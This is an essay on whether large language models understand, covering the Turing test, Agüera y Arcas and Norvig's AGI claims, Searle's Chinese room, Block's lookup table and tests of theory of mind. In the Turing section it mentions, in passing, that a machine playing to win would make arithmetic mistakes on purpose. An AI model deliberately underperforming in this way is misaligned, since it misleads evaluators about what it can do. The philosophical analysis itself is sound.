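# Behavior as the test of understanding: Agüera y Arcas, Norvig and Sejnowski on large language models

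## What a behavioral test of understanding is, and who defends one

A behavioral test of understanding judges whether someone or something understands by what it says and does, without looking at how it works inside. Every school exam is one. The idea of testing machines this way dates from 1950, but for decades few machines did well enough to make it urgent. That changed with large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn to predict text and can then converse and carry out tasks described in words. By 2021 the best LLMs could give sensible answers about little stories made up on the spot, and researchers disagreed about whether this showed understanding.

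Three scientists who wrote influential texts on the question between 2021 and 2023 take different positions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2022), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, sees no way to distinguish "real" understanding from "fake". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, treat passing a well-designed test as sufficient for general intelligence, regardless of how the system was built. Terrence Sejnowski (2022), in *Large Language models and the reverse turing test*, is more guarded. He finds no consensus on how to judge whether an LLM understands, doubts that impressive dialogue shows an intelligence like ours, and suspects that a conversation may reveal as much about the person asking the questions as about the model.

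### Turing's game

The British mathematician Alan Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it would require defining "machine" and "think". If the definitions followed ordinary usage, the answer would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which Turing thought absurd. So he replaced the question with one about a game.

Turing described a game in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He later restated the question with a man in the woman's part. This game led to what people now call the Turing test, in which a judge questions a machine and a person by text and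 tries to tell them apart.

The answers are typed so that looks and voices don't affect the result, since Turing saw no sense in penalizing a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions. The interrogator may ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, which the witness declines, a chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for thirty seconds before giving a sum that is wrong by a hundred. Turing later says that a machine playing to win would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose.

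Turing also conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, yet do it so differently from a person that it loses the game. He called this objection very strong and replied only that it need not trouble us if a machine does play well. Losing therefore proves little and only a pass counts, which matters for every later version of the test.

Turing's reply to the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson is the passage closest to the modern dispute. Jefferson had said that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it has felt. Turing answered that, taken strictly, this means the only way to know that anything thinks, including another person, is to be it. In practice we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He then pointed to the oral examination, or viva voce, which examiners use to find out whether a student really understands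 something or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a sonnet-writing machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner says that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr. Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison, the machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Each question builds on the previous answer, so a recording of a good speech would soon fail.

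In the game the judge tries to tell a machine from a person, while in the viva the examiner tries to find out whether the answers hold up. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, points out that the tests LLMs take are typically of the viva kind, and that much depends on the examiner. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation, in which an ordinary user takes the replies at face value, and aggressive probing by an expert looking for weaknesses.

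Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. LLMs have since done much better than that. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants talk for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, prompted to adopt a humanlike persona, was judged to be the human 73 percent of the time, far more often than the real person was. Yet in the same experiments ELIZA, a 1960s program that turns a user's remarks back into questions, was judged human 23 percent of the time, which suggests that a five-minute conversation is a weak test. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one of their participants misidentified the LLM. They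 call claims of a pass premature. Both results can be valid because the two teams used different rules for what counts as "passing the Turing test".

### Evidence, sufficiency, identity

Defenders of behavioral tests may be making any of three claims, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. The weakest is that competent behavior is evidence of understanding. A stronger claim is that anything that behaves competently enough under suitable testing does understand. The strongest is that understanding is nothing more than the ability to behave that way.

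Litmus paper shows the difference between sufficiency and identity. A strip that turns red is enough to call a liquid acidic, but the color is only a sign of the liquid's chemistry, which is what makes it acidic. A person could trust a thorough oral exam in the same way while believing that understanding is something separate from the answers and hidden behind them. On the identity claim, understanding is more like being able to swim. If someone swims well in all conditions, there is no further question about whether they can swim.

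A single system that behaved perfectly but understood nothing would refute both the sufficiency claim and the identity claim, so the best-known objections describe such a system. In John Searle's Chinese room, a man answers in Chinese by following rules for symbols he cannot read. Ned Block's machine looks up every reply in a stored table. Neither example does much to weaken the evidence claim, which a critic can weaken only by showing that real systems often pass behavioral tests for the wrong reasons.

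Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, describe such a case. BERT, an earlier language model, came close to human scores on a test that gives an argument (say, that felons should be allowed to vote) and asks which of two statements is consistent with it. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the right choice. When they altered the questions to remove this cue, BERT did no better than guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer worry that models with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers can exploit far subtler correlations, so we may learn little about a machine from a test that works well on people. This is a serious worry, but the researchers discovered BERT's reliance on the cue by using a better behavioral test, so the case counts more against trusting any one test than against behavioral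 testing in general.

The cognitive scientist Sean Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, calls the behavioral view the "duck test". In one formulation, behaving as if it understands is sufficient for a model to understand. In another, behavior is only evidence, since what looks, swims and quacks like a duck is *probably* a duck. These two claims are easy to confuse. Trott calls the opposing view "axiomatic rejection". It holds that LLMs cannot understand because they lack some necessary ingredient, so any test of understanding they pass must be a bad one. The duck test also raises awkward questions, such as how many tests a model must pass and whether passing means matching the average person.

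Turing's position doesn't exactly match any of the three claims. He could not have equated thinking with success in the imitation game, because he allowed that a machine might think in an unhumanlike way and lose. The claim that success is sufficient for thinking is closer to his view, but he declined to discuss whether machines can think, which is the question that claim would answer. Rapaport reads the test as an account of how people come to regard a machine as intelligent. Agüera y Arcas makes a stronger claim in an endnote, that convincing imitation of a human is the only way to test for "real" intelligence in a machine. That goes further than Turing's concession about unhumanlike thinking allows.

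### Rival criteria and three separate words

People who reject the behavioral criterion usually propose another. Some require a particular kind of internal machinery, such as a mental model of causes and situations. Some require contact with the world, because a model trained only on text has never felt the sensation that "tickle" refers to. Others reserve understanding for living brains, or for things built very much like them. Still others require felt experience, as Jefferson did when he asked for emotions behind a machine's sonnet.

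Much of the sympathy for behavioral tests comes from functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, whatever they are made of. Sejnowski is wary of this view. He argues that a computer can run many programs on the same hardware, but in a brain the hardware is the software, because learning changes the tissue and no two brains are identical. This is one reason not to count him as a behavioral purist. The criteria for understanding are also not always mutually exclusive. Trott notes that someone may think understanding requires an inner model of a situation and then design experiments to find out whether an LLM has acquired one.

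The dispute also involves three words that people often use interchangeably. Understanding is always of something, such as a sentence or a joke. Intelligence is a broader capacity to learn and solve problems, and it comes in degrees. Consciousness here means felt experience. Turing granted that consciousness was mysterious but denied that anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

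Agüera y Arcas, Norvig and Sejnowski differ in how they separate understanding, general intelligence and consciousness. Agüera y Arcas holds that we can meaningfully test whether a machine understands a concept, as teachers test students, but that it is unclear how anyone could test whether its feelings are real. He nevertheless suggests that learning complex sequences and interacting socially may be enough to produce consciousness. In the later essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig advise keeping consciousness and sentience out of the definition of general intelligence, since no account of either would change how well a system performs a task. Sejnowski distrusts the whole vocabulary. He compares it to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off, and expects research on brains and LLMs to supply better concepts. Arguing that a model understands a story is therefore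 not the same as arguing that it has general intelligence, still less that it feels anything.

### The models, the authors and the dates

The texts of 2021 and 2022 mostly discuss two models, LaMDA and GPT-3. LaMDA, which Google built for conversation, had 137 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Google first trained it on a huge archive of web pages, then tuned it on a few thousand turns of dialogue that human raters had labeled for qualities such as sensibleness and specificity. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Agüera y Arcas remarks that researchers, raters and early testers held most of the conversations with such systems. He concedes that his own published exchanges are anecdotal and that LaMDA's replies were sometimes nonsensical.

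He was a vice president and fellow at Google Research when he wrote the essay, and the model he wrote about was his employer's. A longer draft appeared on Medium on December 16, 2021, and the version in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, followed in spring 2022. He has since taken a firmer position. Introducing an interview with him, the Poggio Lab at MIT says his view in his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* is that LLMs have real intelligence rather than an imitation of it.

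Sejnowski is a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute and the University of California, San Diego, who helped develop learning methods for neural networks in the 1980s. His paper circulated as a preprint in July 2022, just after three published interviews with LLMs had led to very different conclusions. It appeared in 2023 in *Neural Computation*, where he is editor-in-chief (Salk Institute, 2023).

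Peter Norvig, a computer scientist and former director of research at Google, was at Stanford when he and Agüera y Arcas published their essay in the magazine *Noema* in October 2023. ChatGPT was by then in wide use, and they made a correspondingly larger claim, that the models of the day had already achieved the most important parts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do a very wide range of tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023) replied within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*.

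### A divided field

Specialists were split when these texts appeared. Mitchell and Krakauer surveyed the debate in a paper that Sejnowski edited for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They describe one camp that thinks LLMs have true understanding and some general reasoning ability. The other camp holds that predicting words teaches a model the form of language but not its meaning, and that anyone who thinks otherwise is under the same illusion as ELIZA's users. They cite a 2022 poll of language researchers in which 51 percent agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49 percent disagreed.

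For that poll, reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked whether some such model *could* understand, given enough data and computing power, not whether any existing model did. They deliberately left "understand" undefined. Mitchell and Krakauer give the number of respondents as 480, but the percentages come from the 327 who had recently published at least two papers in the field. Agreement rose to 67 percent for models that also have access to images or other data besides text. On the original question, 61 percent of researchers in the United States agreed, compared with 31 percent in Europe. The sample leaned heavily American, so the even split may overstate agreement in the field as a whole.

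On another poll item, more directly relevant to behavioral tests, only 36 percent agreed that text-only tests can, even in principle, measure how well a model understands language. Some researchers evidently believed that a machine could learn to understand language from text, but that no text-only test would show that it had.

In a newer poll, reported in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers from several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29 percent called current LLM-based systems intelligent, but only 36 percent ticked language understanding as an ability those systems lack. Højer and colleagues take the second figure as a change since 2022. The comparison is shaky because the earlier question concerned what was possible in principle, and leaving a box blank is not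 the same as crediting a model with the ability. In the same list, 47 percent left embodiment unticked, though a chatbot plainly lacks it. The answers on testing are easier to interpret, with 62 percent believing that no existing test adequately measures intelligence. The most popular candidate, with 37 percent, was a test of generalization, meaning how a system handles material unlike its training data.

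All of this concerns the models of early 2025, and the argument has continued since. Four scholars at the University of California, San Diego, argue in a *Nature* Comment that AGI has already arrived, according to Johnson's report for the university. Turing did not think a poll could settle whether machines think, but he did expect usage to change. He wrote that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of thinking machines without expecting to be contradicted. Rapaport judges that everyday speech has changed in this way but educated opinion has not yet.

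## Agüera y Arcas: no test separates real understanding from fake

Agüera y Arcas argues in the abstract of his *Daedalus* essay that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense." He wrote the essay against the common dismissal of language models as "just statistics". A claim is falsifiable if some observation could show it to be wrong, and he suspects that the charge that models merely fake understanding is often unfalsifiable.

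### The argument in steps

Agüera y Arcas starts from the view that concepts are patterns "of correlation, association, and generalization". On this view, someone who has the concept of a bottle has learned how bottles relate to glass, drinking, breaking and so on. A neural network of the right design, whether a brain or a program, can learn such patterns from any input, including sight, touch and text. Learning from text alone may be slow. He grants that people need far less data than an LLM does, perhaps because they have bodies, teachers, or knowledge that evolution built into their brains. But he thinks LLMs eventually learn much of what people know.

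For Agüera y Arcas, then, understanding comes in degrees. It may be shallow or subtle, with or without bodily skill or emotion, but he sees no point where it turns from fake to real. People can test for it, as teachers test students. Suppose a model passes and a critic still insists that it only shuffles symbols. If the critic can name a further test, someone can run it. If no test would count, the critic's claim is unfalsifiable, and Agüera y Arcas groups it with claims about philosophical zombies, imagined beings that behave exactly like people but have no inner experience. He concludes that until somebody can tell real understanding from fake, "we should probably just retire the idea of 'fake understanding.'"

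Agüera y Arcas is only advising people to drop a distinction between real and fake understanding that they cannot apply, and the advice no longer holds if someone finds a way to apply it. If nothing could show that a model's understanding is fake once it has passed every test, nothing could show that it is real in some sense beyond passing, either. That leaves only tested competence to judge, so a great deal depends on how good the tests are.

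### Glasses, violins and Helen Keller

Agüera y Arcas's own tests were conversations with LaMDA. In the best known, he described Alice putting her glasses in a drawer and leaving the room. Bob then sneaks in and hides them under a sofa cushion. When he asked where Alice would look first, LaMDA answered that she would look in the drawer, and added that Bob had moved the glasses. The right answer depends on where Alice thinks the glasses are, so psychologists use problems like this, called false-belief tasks, to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel.

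Agüera y Arcas also tested LaMDA on everyday physics. When he wrote that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", LaMDA identified the bottle as the thing that broke. When the story was a violin dropped on a bowling ball, LaMDA picked the violin. Grammar alone doesn't settle what "it" means here, and a rule like "choose the thing underneath" would get the violin wrong. In an endnote he adds that no web page had described these mishaps, so LaMDA was not just repeating one. But a model that always chose the more breakable object would also get both right, and detecting that rule would require stories in which the fragile object survives.

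Agüera y Arcas uses the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to answer the worry that a text-only model can't know what words refer to. In 1929 Keller wrote that pink made her think of a baby's cheek or a gentle southern breeze, and that one kind of brown was like withered hands. He sees LaMDA's talk of its favorite smells similarly, as associations learned through language from other people's experiences. Bender and Katz (2026) object in their slides that he is appropriating the experiences of disabled people and cannot show that LLMs are like people, with internal lives and relationships.

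Keller's case also shows less than Agüera y Arcas needs. It shows that someone can have a rich concept without the matching sense, but her concepts of color were connected to things she had touched and smelled, while LaMDA's words are connected only to other words. In the longer 2021 draft, he tried to address this difference by imagining a very well-read person with no sight, hearing, touch, taste or smell, and no memories of their own life, which he admitted was a stretch.

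Agüera y Arcas made a larger concession about LaMDA's claim that its favorite island was Crete. He calls this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk that is indifferent to the truth. LaMDA had never been anywhere, but its training favored specific answers, so it made up a favorite island and then stuck to it. This concession does little to weaken the examples of the glasses and the violin, which have right answers. But he published only a few exchanges. He thought they were "not in any way atypical", but a reader can't tell from them whether LaMDA would have answered correctly if the story had been slightly different.

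### What happens when the story changes

Other researchers soon checked this with newer models. In early 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3, passed false-belief tasks at about the level of nine-year-olds. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to Kosinski's stories that should have changed the answer.

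In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 gave a 99 percent probability to the right continuation, that she believes it holds chocolate. Ullman then made the bag transparent, and the model still gave chocolate a 95 percent probability. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. When Ullman asked where Mark thought the cat was, GPT-3.5 gave the basket 99 percent, though Mark had moved the cat himself. On a second question about the transparent bag, an accidental double space flipped the model's answer.

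Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh average performance. If a machine answers a hundred easy multiplications correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we shouldn't say it has 99 percent learned to multiply.

Later models did better on the standard tasks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kosinski found GPT-4 solved about as many of forty newly written tasks as six-year-olds do. Agüera y Arcas co-wrote a 2024 study in which GPT-4 and another model matched or came close to adults on questions about what one person thinks another person thinks. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024), Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen altered the transparent-container story bit by bit to find out why models fail it. They concluded that models often miss the step from seeing a transparent container to knowing what is in it, which is a gap in common sense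 about containers but not necessarily about minds.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) ran the most useful recent check in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They wrote new stories using Ullman's changes, since his originals might by then have been in the training data. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok-3-mini, all "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. A full score required a correct answer and a correct explanation. The last column below averages the four models' scores.

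| Change to the story | Ullman: probability GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer | de Haan and colleagues: average score of four reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| The bag or box is transparent | 95% | 94% |
| The person cannot read the label or sign | 98% | 81% |
| A trusted friend has said what is inside | 97% | 94% |
| The person filled the container and wrote the label | 87% | 88% |
| Both hiding places are transparent | 94% | 13% |
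| The object is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0% |
| A phone call has announced the move | 97% | 100% |
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 99% | No score reported |

These models handle most of the changes but still fail where the object is in plain view. In one such story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. All four models answered that Adu would look on the chest when he returned, and Claude's reasoning summary labeled the story a "classic false belief task". De Haan and colleagues suspect that the change is trivial only for someone who can picture the scene.

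The zero calls for some caution because the new version omits a sentence from Ullman's in which John looks around the room. Without it, a person might also answer that Adu would head for the chest first. De Haan and colleagues report no human scores on these stories, and their sample is small. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) criticizes this line of research for drawing general conclusions from a few closed commercial models.

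The results are mixed for Agüera y Arcas. GPT-3.5 succeeded on the popcorn story but failed when the bag became transparent, so its success can reasonably be called fake, and "fake understanding" is a useful idea. But it took a test made up of more questions to show this. De Haan and colleagues accept both points. They treat acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it, but still think Ullman's complaint makes sense, because the lack of understanding is visible in the answers.

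### The artificial kidney

In *What is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas (2025) turns the advice about "fake understanding" into a general rule that scientists should distrust any claim that something appears to be X on every test anyone can devise but is really Y. He argues that nobody could justify such a claim without appealing to faith instead of science.

The rule is based on functionalism, which he explains through mathematics. A function relates inputs to outputs, and two functions *f* and *g* are the same if *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every input *x*, no matter how they are computed. He then imagines an artificial kidney, made of carbon nanotubes, that works for a hundred years, and says it passes the "Kidney Turing Test". It is a kidney because of what it does in the body, not because of its atoms, and a patient who needed it wouldn't care about the material.

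Agüera y Arcas (2025) makes the same case in an essay for the Long Now Foundation, this time arguing from Turing's proof that a single universal machine can run a description of any other computing machine and produce the same results. He writes that "imitation is the real thing" if intelligence is a function in this sense.

The kidney is an easy case because doctors agree on what a kidney has to do. People don't agree on what understanding requires, and some critics deny that it is only a matter of what a system does. The mathematical definition also requires two systems to match on *every* input. A test tries only some inputs, so even a committed functionalist has to infer equivalence from a limited sample. That inference can be wrong, since a system can pass on one input and fail on a similar one, as GPT-3.5 did when it answered correctly about the opaque bag and incorrectly about the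 transparent bag.

### Searle's Chinese room

The best-known claim of the kind Agüera y Arcas distrusts comes from the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself in the Chinese room, following rules for symbols he cannot read. His answers are so good that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

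According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle was answering researchers who claimed in the late 1970s that their programs literally understood sentences. In later summaries, he argued that a program manipulates symbols by their form (syntax), which can't by itself produce the meanings (semantics) that minds have. He held that understanding depends on the causal powers of brains.

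Agüera y Arcas can't simply dismiss the Chinese room as unfalsifiable, because the man inside can report that he doesn't understand, even though no question from outside would reveal it. A better reply is that the man is only one part of the system, so his report doesn't settle whether the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could carry out the whole process in his head and still understand nothing. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) by comparing the man to Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out to Dr. Jekyll, who might know Chinese even though Hyde doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case by David Cole, who imagines that each of his neurons is conscious. None of them would understand English, and they would find it hard to believe that together they produce someone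 who does.

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, estimates that matching a current LLM by hand in the Chinese room would take Searle tens of thousands of lifetimes of error-free work. People picture a man with a thick rulebook, and their intuitions about him may be worthless for a process of that size. Schwitzgebel concludes only that Searle hasn't ruled out that the room understands Chinese.

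Searle also remarked that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet. Agüera y Arcas answers that life is computational. A cell reads instructions from DNA and builds proteins, and the mathematician John von Neumann had deduced that anything that reproduces itself must work in much this way. But a simulated cell makes no actual proteins, which is Searle's point. A simulated calculator, however, really does add. The biology doesn't settle the dispute, which is about whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition.

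### Differences that no test shows

A difference can be real even if nobody can detect it. The number of fish in a certain lake on a certain day in 1300 was either odd or even, though no one will ever know which. Similarly, even if no test can separate real understanding from fake, the two may still differ. Agüera y Arcas could reply that someone could have counted the fish, and that everyone knows what counting them would have involved. A critic who thinks fake understanding would escape every possible test can't describe any comparable way to detect it.

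That is a good reply about understanding, because a person who understands a bridge or a joke can do things that others can't. It works less well for felt experience, because people know about their own experience without testing for it.

Critics can also point out that looking inside a model is itself a test. Ullman notes that people judge minds partly by the process behind the behavior. Nobody feels obliged to answer a recorded "have a nice day" triggered by a sensor. He therefore thinks one can trust false-belief tasks for children and still doubt a machine that passes them, because children learn from far less input and there is reason to think they are built differently.

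A program that looks up its answers and one that works them out may compute the same function in the mathematical sense. But functionalist philosophers usually define mental states by their causal relations to one another as well as to inputs and outputs, and the two programs differ under that definition. A functionalist can therefore ask to examine a system's inner workings. Agüera y Arcas denies that his view treats people as "black boxes", so he has no reason to refuse. He remarked in 2022 that LaMDA's code runs to a few hundred lines and explains little about its conversation, but what the model learned is in its billions of parameters. He can fairly ask, though, how anyone would know which inner workings amount to understanding, except by studying systems whose behavior has already convinced us that they understand.

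### Mimics

Schwitzgebel bases his mimicry argument on cases like a toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on. The word is good evidence that a person intends to greet someone, but not that the toy does, because its maker chose the sound for its effect on listeners. A mimic has a surface feature because that feature resembles one in something else, which an audience takes as a sign of a deeper trait. For example, viceroy butterflies look like toxic monarchs, and predators leave them alone. Viceroys may be toxic too, but their wings aren't evidence of it.

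Schwitzgebel counts models like GPT-3 as mimics because their developers trained them to produce text that resembles human writing. Such text is a sign of consciousness and linguistic understanding in people but not in mimics, though it doesn't show that mimics lack either. Agüera y Arcas had described this problem himself when he explained where LaMDA got its favorite island.

The argument is weaker where an answer can be right or wrong, because a machine can't seem to solve one new problem after another without solving them, though it can seem to have a preference it lacks. Schwitzgebel exempts AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, because its training rewarded it for winning rather than for looking like a Go player. He thinks the argument applies less straightforwardly to chatbots whose developers also train them to be correct, but that it still applies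 because imitation remains at their core. The models that de Haan and colleagues tested were trained this way, on problems with checkable answers, so their scores on the altered stories are better evidence than anything a chatbot says about its feelings.

### From "unaskable" to "yes"

Agüera y Arcas has changed his position most on feelings. In the December 2021 draft, he wrote that a model could tell truths about its own experience only once it had any, "which, today, it does not". The *Daedalus* version omits that sentence. There, he recounts asking LaMDA whether it was a philosophical zombie. LaMDA replied that it had consciousness and feelings, and that he couldn't prove he wasn't a zombie either. He granted that this proved nothing, and called the question of LaMDA's inner life "both unknowable and unaskable in any rigorous sense".

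In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig advised keeping consciousness separate from intelligence and wrote that the debate about consciousness "isn't currently resolvable". They argued that asking a model whether it is conscious doesn't help, because believers accept a yes, skeptics call it parroting, and developers can tune a model to give either answer.

Two years later, in the Long Now essay, Agüera y Arcas asks whether modern AI models are conscious and replies, "In this account, yes." The account draws on the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who identifies consciousness with awareness of one's own awareness. Social animals have to model other minds, including what those minds think of them, and in doing so they come to model themselves. Agüera y Arcas argues that a chatbot also has to model its user, and what the user thinks of it, to be a helpful assistant.

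Agüera y Arcas uses the idea of a "fruit zombie" to answer people who suspect that a language model might do all this without inner experience. If an animal walks through a forest and eats only the fruit, nobody wonders whether it picks fruit without recognizing it, because recognizing fruit is simply being able to pick it out. He thinks consciousness is also an ability, the ability to deal with other minds.

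The comparison assumes that experience is an ability, which those who take zombies seriously deny, though few people would disagree with him about the fruit. He did not reach his "yes" through a new test. He already found Graziano's account convincing in 2022, and then asked, "What about how it feels?" In 2025 he answers that such feelings are "spun out of complex webs of memory and association", though he allows that perhaps no explanation will satisfy everyone. In 2023 he and Norvig had complained that some proposed measures of consciousness rest on unfalsifiable theories, and a skeptic could now ask him what observation would show his own account to be wrong.

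## Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: a well-built test is enough

In their *Noema* essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig set consciousness aside and argue that the best language models of 2023 were already competent enough to count as generally intelligent, even though the models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. They write that fixing every such flaw would mean building a superintelligence, which is a different project.

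### Five kinds of generality

Earlier AI systems each did one job. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments, and IBM's Deep Blue only played chess. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call the newer models general in five ways. The models cover almost any topic that people have written about online, and they perform many tasks, from summarizing to customer support. Some handle modalities besides text, such as images, audio or robot sensors. They converse in dozens of languages, and can translate between two languages even if their training data had no example translations for that pair. Finally, a user can describe a new task and the model will attempt it, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call instructability.

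Agüera y Arcas and Norvig emphasize instructability, which depends on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from the prompt alone. One of their examples uses an invented word, "equiantonyms", for opposites that have the same number of letters. A model that answers "love" and "hate" has applied a definition it received one sentence earlier. Even a system trained on many tasks is narrow if it can do only what its engineers planned for, but in-context learning lets a model take on any task a user can describe. They conclude that these models are competent at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, provided that people can put the question and answer into words and measure the result.

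They compare the models to the ENIAC of 1945. It was slow and unreliable by later standards, but its instructions could run in sequence, repeat in loops and branch on a condition, so people now recognize it as the first general-purpose electronic computer. The comparison leaves out an important difference. Mathematicians can prove that a machine with such instructions can run any program, given enough memory and time, but nobody has a similar proof for in-context learning. A model will attempt nearly any task, but only testing can show whether it does a particular task well.

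Agüera y Arcas and Norvig want people to judge general intelligence with a "multidimensional scorecard" instead of a yes-or-no threshold. They describe both a "meaningful discontinuity" between narrow and general systems and a general intelligence that grows continuously. These claims are compatible if the range of tasks systems could do jumped while performance on each task improved gradually. But they never decide which scores are high enough to count as AGI, and without that decision a scorecard can't show that AGI has arrived.

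### Can a network learn anything a computer can do?

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig disagree with critics who believe that neural networks can't reason without built-in symbols and logical rules. They argue that networks are very good at "doing anything a computer can do". They write that a network can learn to approximate any function a computer can compute, to any accuracy, from examples of the function's inputs and outputs.

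This combines two claims. The first is that a network exists whose parameters, also called weights, can be set to come close to the desired function. Mathematicians have proved this for very wide classes of functions. The second is that training on examples will find those weights, which is false in general. For a function of 100 yes-or-no inputs, there are 2^100 possible combinations, or about 10^30, so a billion examples leave almost all of them unseen. A network may find a simple pattern if the function has one, but if it has none, the examples give no information about the remaining cases.

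Encryption is a clearer counterexample. A laptop can easily compute a cipher with a fixed key, but a good cipher makes it infeasible to predict new outputs from old ones. If training could learn every computable function from examples, it could break all such ciphers.

The claim that suitable weights exist is enough to answer a critic who thinks networks are incapable in principle. It doesn't show that any particular model has learned a particular skill. For instance, weights for multiplying five-digit numbers exist, but the LLMs of 2023 often got these multiplications wrong.

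### When a test is not sufficient

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig ask whether each criticism is prescriptive or empirical. An empirical criticism is a prediction that AI built in a certain way won't work, so a system built that way refutes it by passing a well-constructed test. A prescriptive criticism is a demand that a system be built in a certain way as well as pass the test. They reject such demands because they think passing should be enough, and if the wrong systems pass, the remedy is to change the test.

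This rule makes it hard to find evidence against a behavioral criterion. If a system passes a test but everyone agrees that it isn't intelligent, a defender can always blame the test and propose a better one, so no single counterexample can refute the view that *some* behavioral test would be sufficient. Agüera y Arcas objected that talk of "fake understanding" is unfalsifiable, but his own rule is open to the same objection.

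The rule works better as practical advice. When BERT scored well by relying on words like "not", researchers removed the cue and the score collapsed, so amending the test worked. The rule would be poor advice if every amended test were soon passed by a system that failed on trivial changes, or if the only evidence against a system that passed came from looking inside it. Someone who amends a test must have a reason to think that the system that passed lacks intelligence. If the reason is a wrong answer to some other question, the criterion is still behavioral, but if the reason is how the system works, they have accepted a prescriptive criticism.

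### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block described such a system in 1981. His machine stores a sensible reply to anything an interrogator might type at any point in a conversation of up to an hour, with the replies modeled on those of a fictional Aunt Bertha. It looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. The machine would pass any Turing test of that length, but the intelligence behind its replies is Aunt Bertha's. Block says the machine itself "has the intelligence of a toaster", as Shieber (2006) recounts in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*

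Nobody could build this machine, because a full table would need an entry for every possible exchange. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^100 = 10^400 possible exchanges of 100 words. Most would be gibberish, but even if only ten words could sensibly follow at each point, 10^100 exchanges would remain, far more than the about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

In *Artificial neural networks are making strides towards consciousness*, an essay for *The Economist*, Agüera y Arcas (2022) argued that LaMDA couldn't just be reciting memorized text. He asked it to complete "A wing is for producing", a phrase for which Google had found no exact match, and it answered "lift". He argued that no training data could cover every sequence of words, and that LaMDA's 137 billion parameters couldn't store them all anyway. According to *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Turing's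 remarks in a 1952 broadcast suggest a similar argument.

Shieber formalized the argument and developed it at greater length in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He counts a machine as having a general ability to converse if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. A judge tries *k* of them at random and passes the machine only if it responds sensibly in more than three quarters. The chance that a machine without the ability passes is then less than *e*^(−*k*/16), which for 1,000 conversations is about 1 in 10^27.

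Shieber then points out that a machine that only memorizes needs storage that grows exponentially with the conversation's length. He estimates that the universe can hold at most about 10^120 bits of information, and raises this to 10^200 to be safe. The base-2 logarithm of 10^200 is a little under 670. English carries about five bits per word, so even a memory of that size could cover conversations of only about 140 words, which people can speak in less than a minute. By the same arithmetic, if each of LaMDA's parameters takes up 16 bits, a table that fits in its memory would run out after about eight words.

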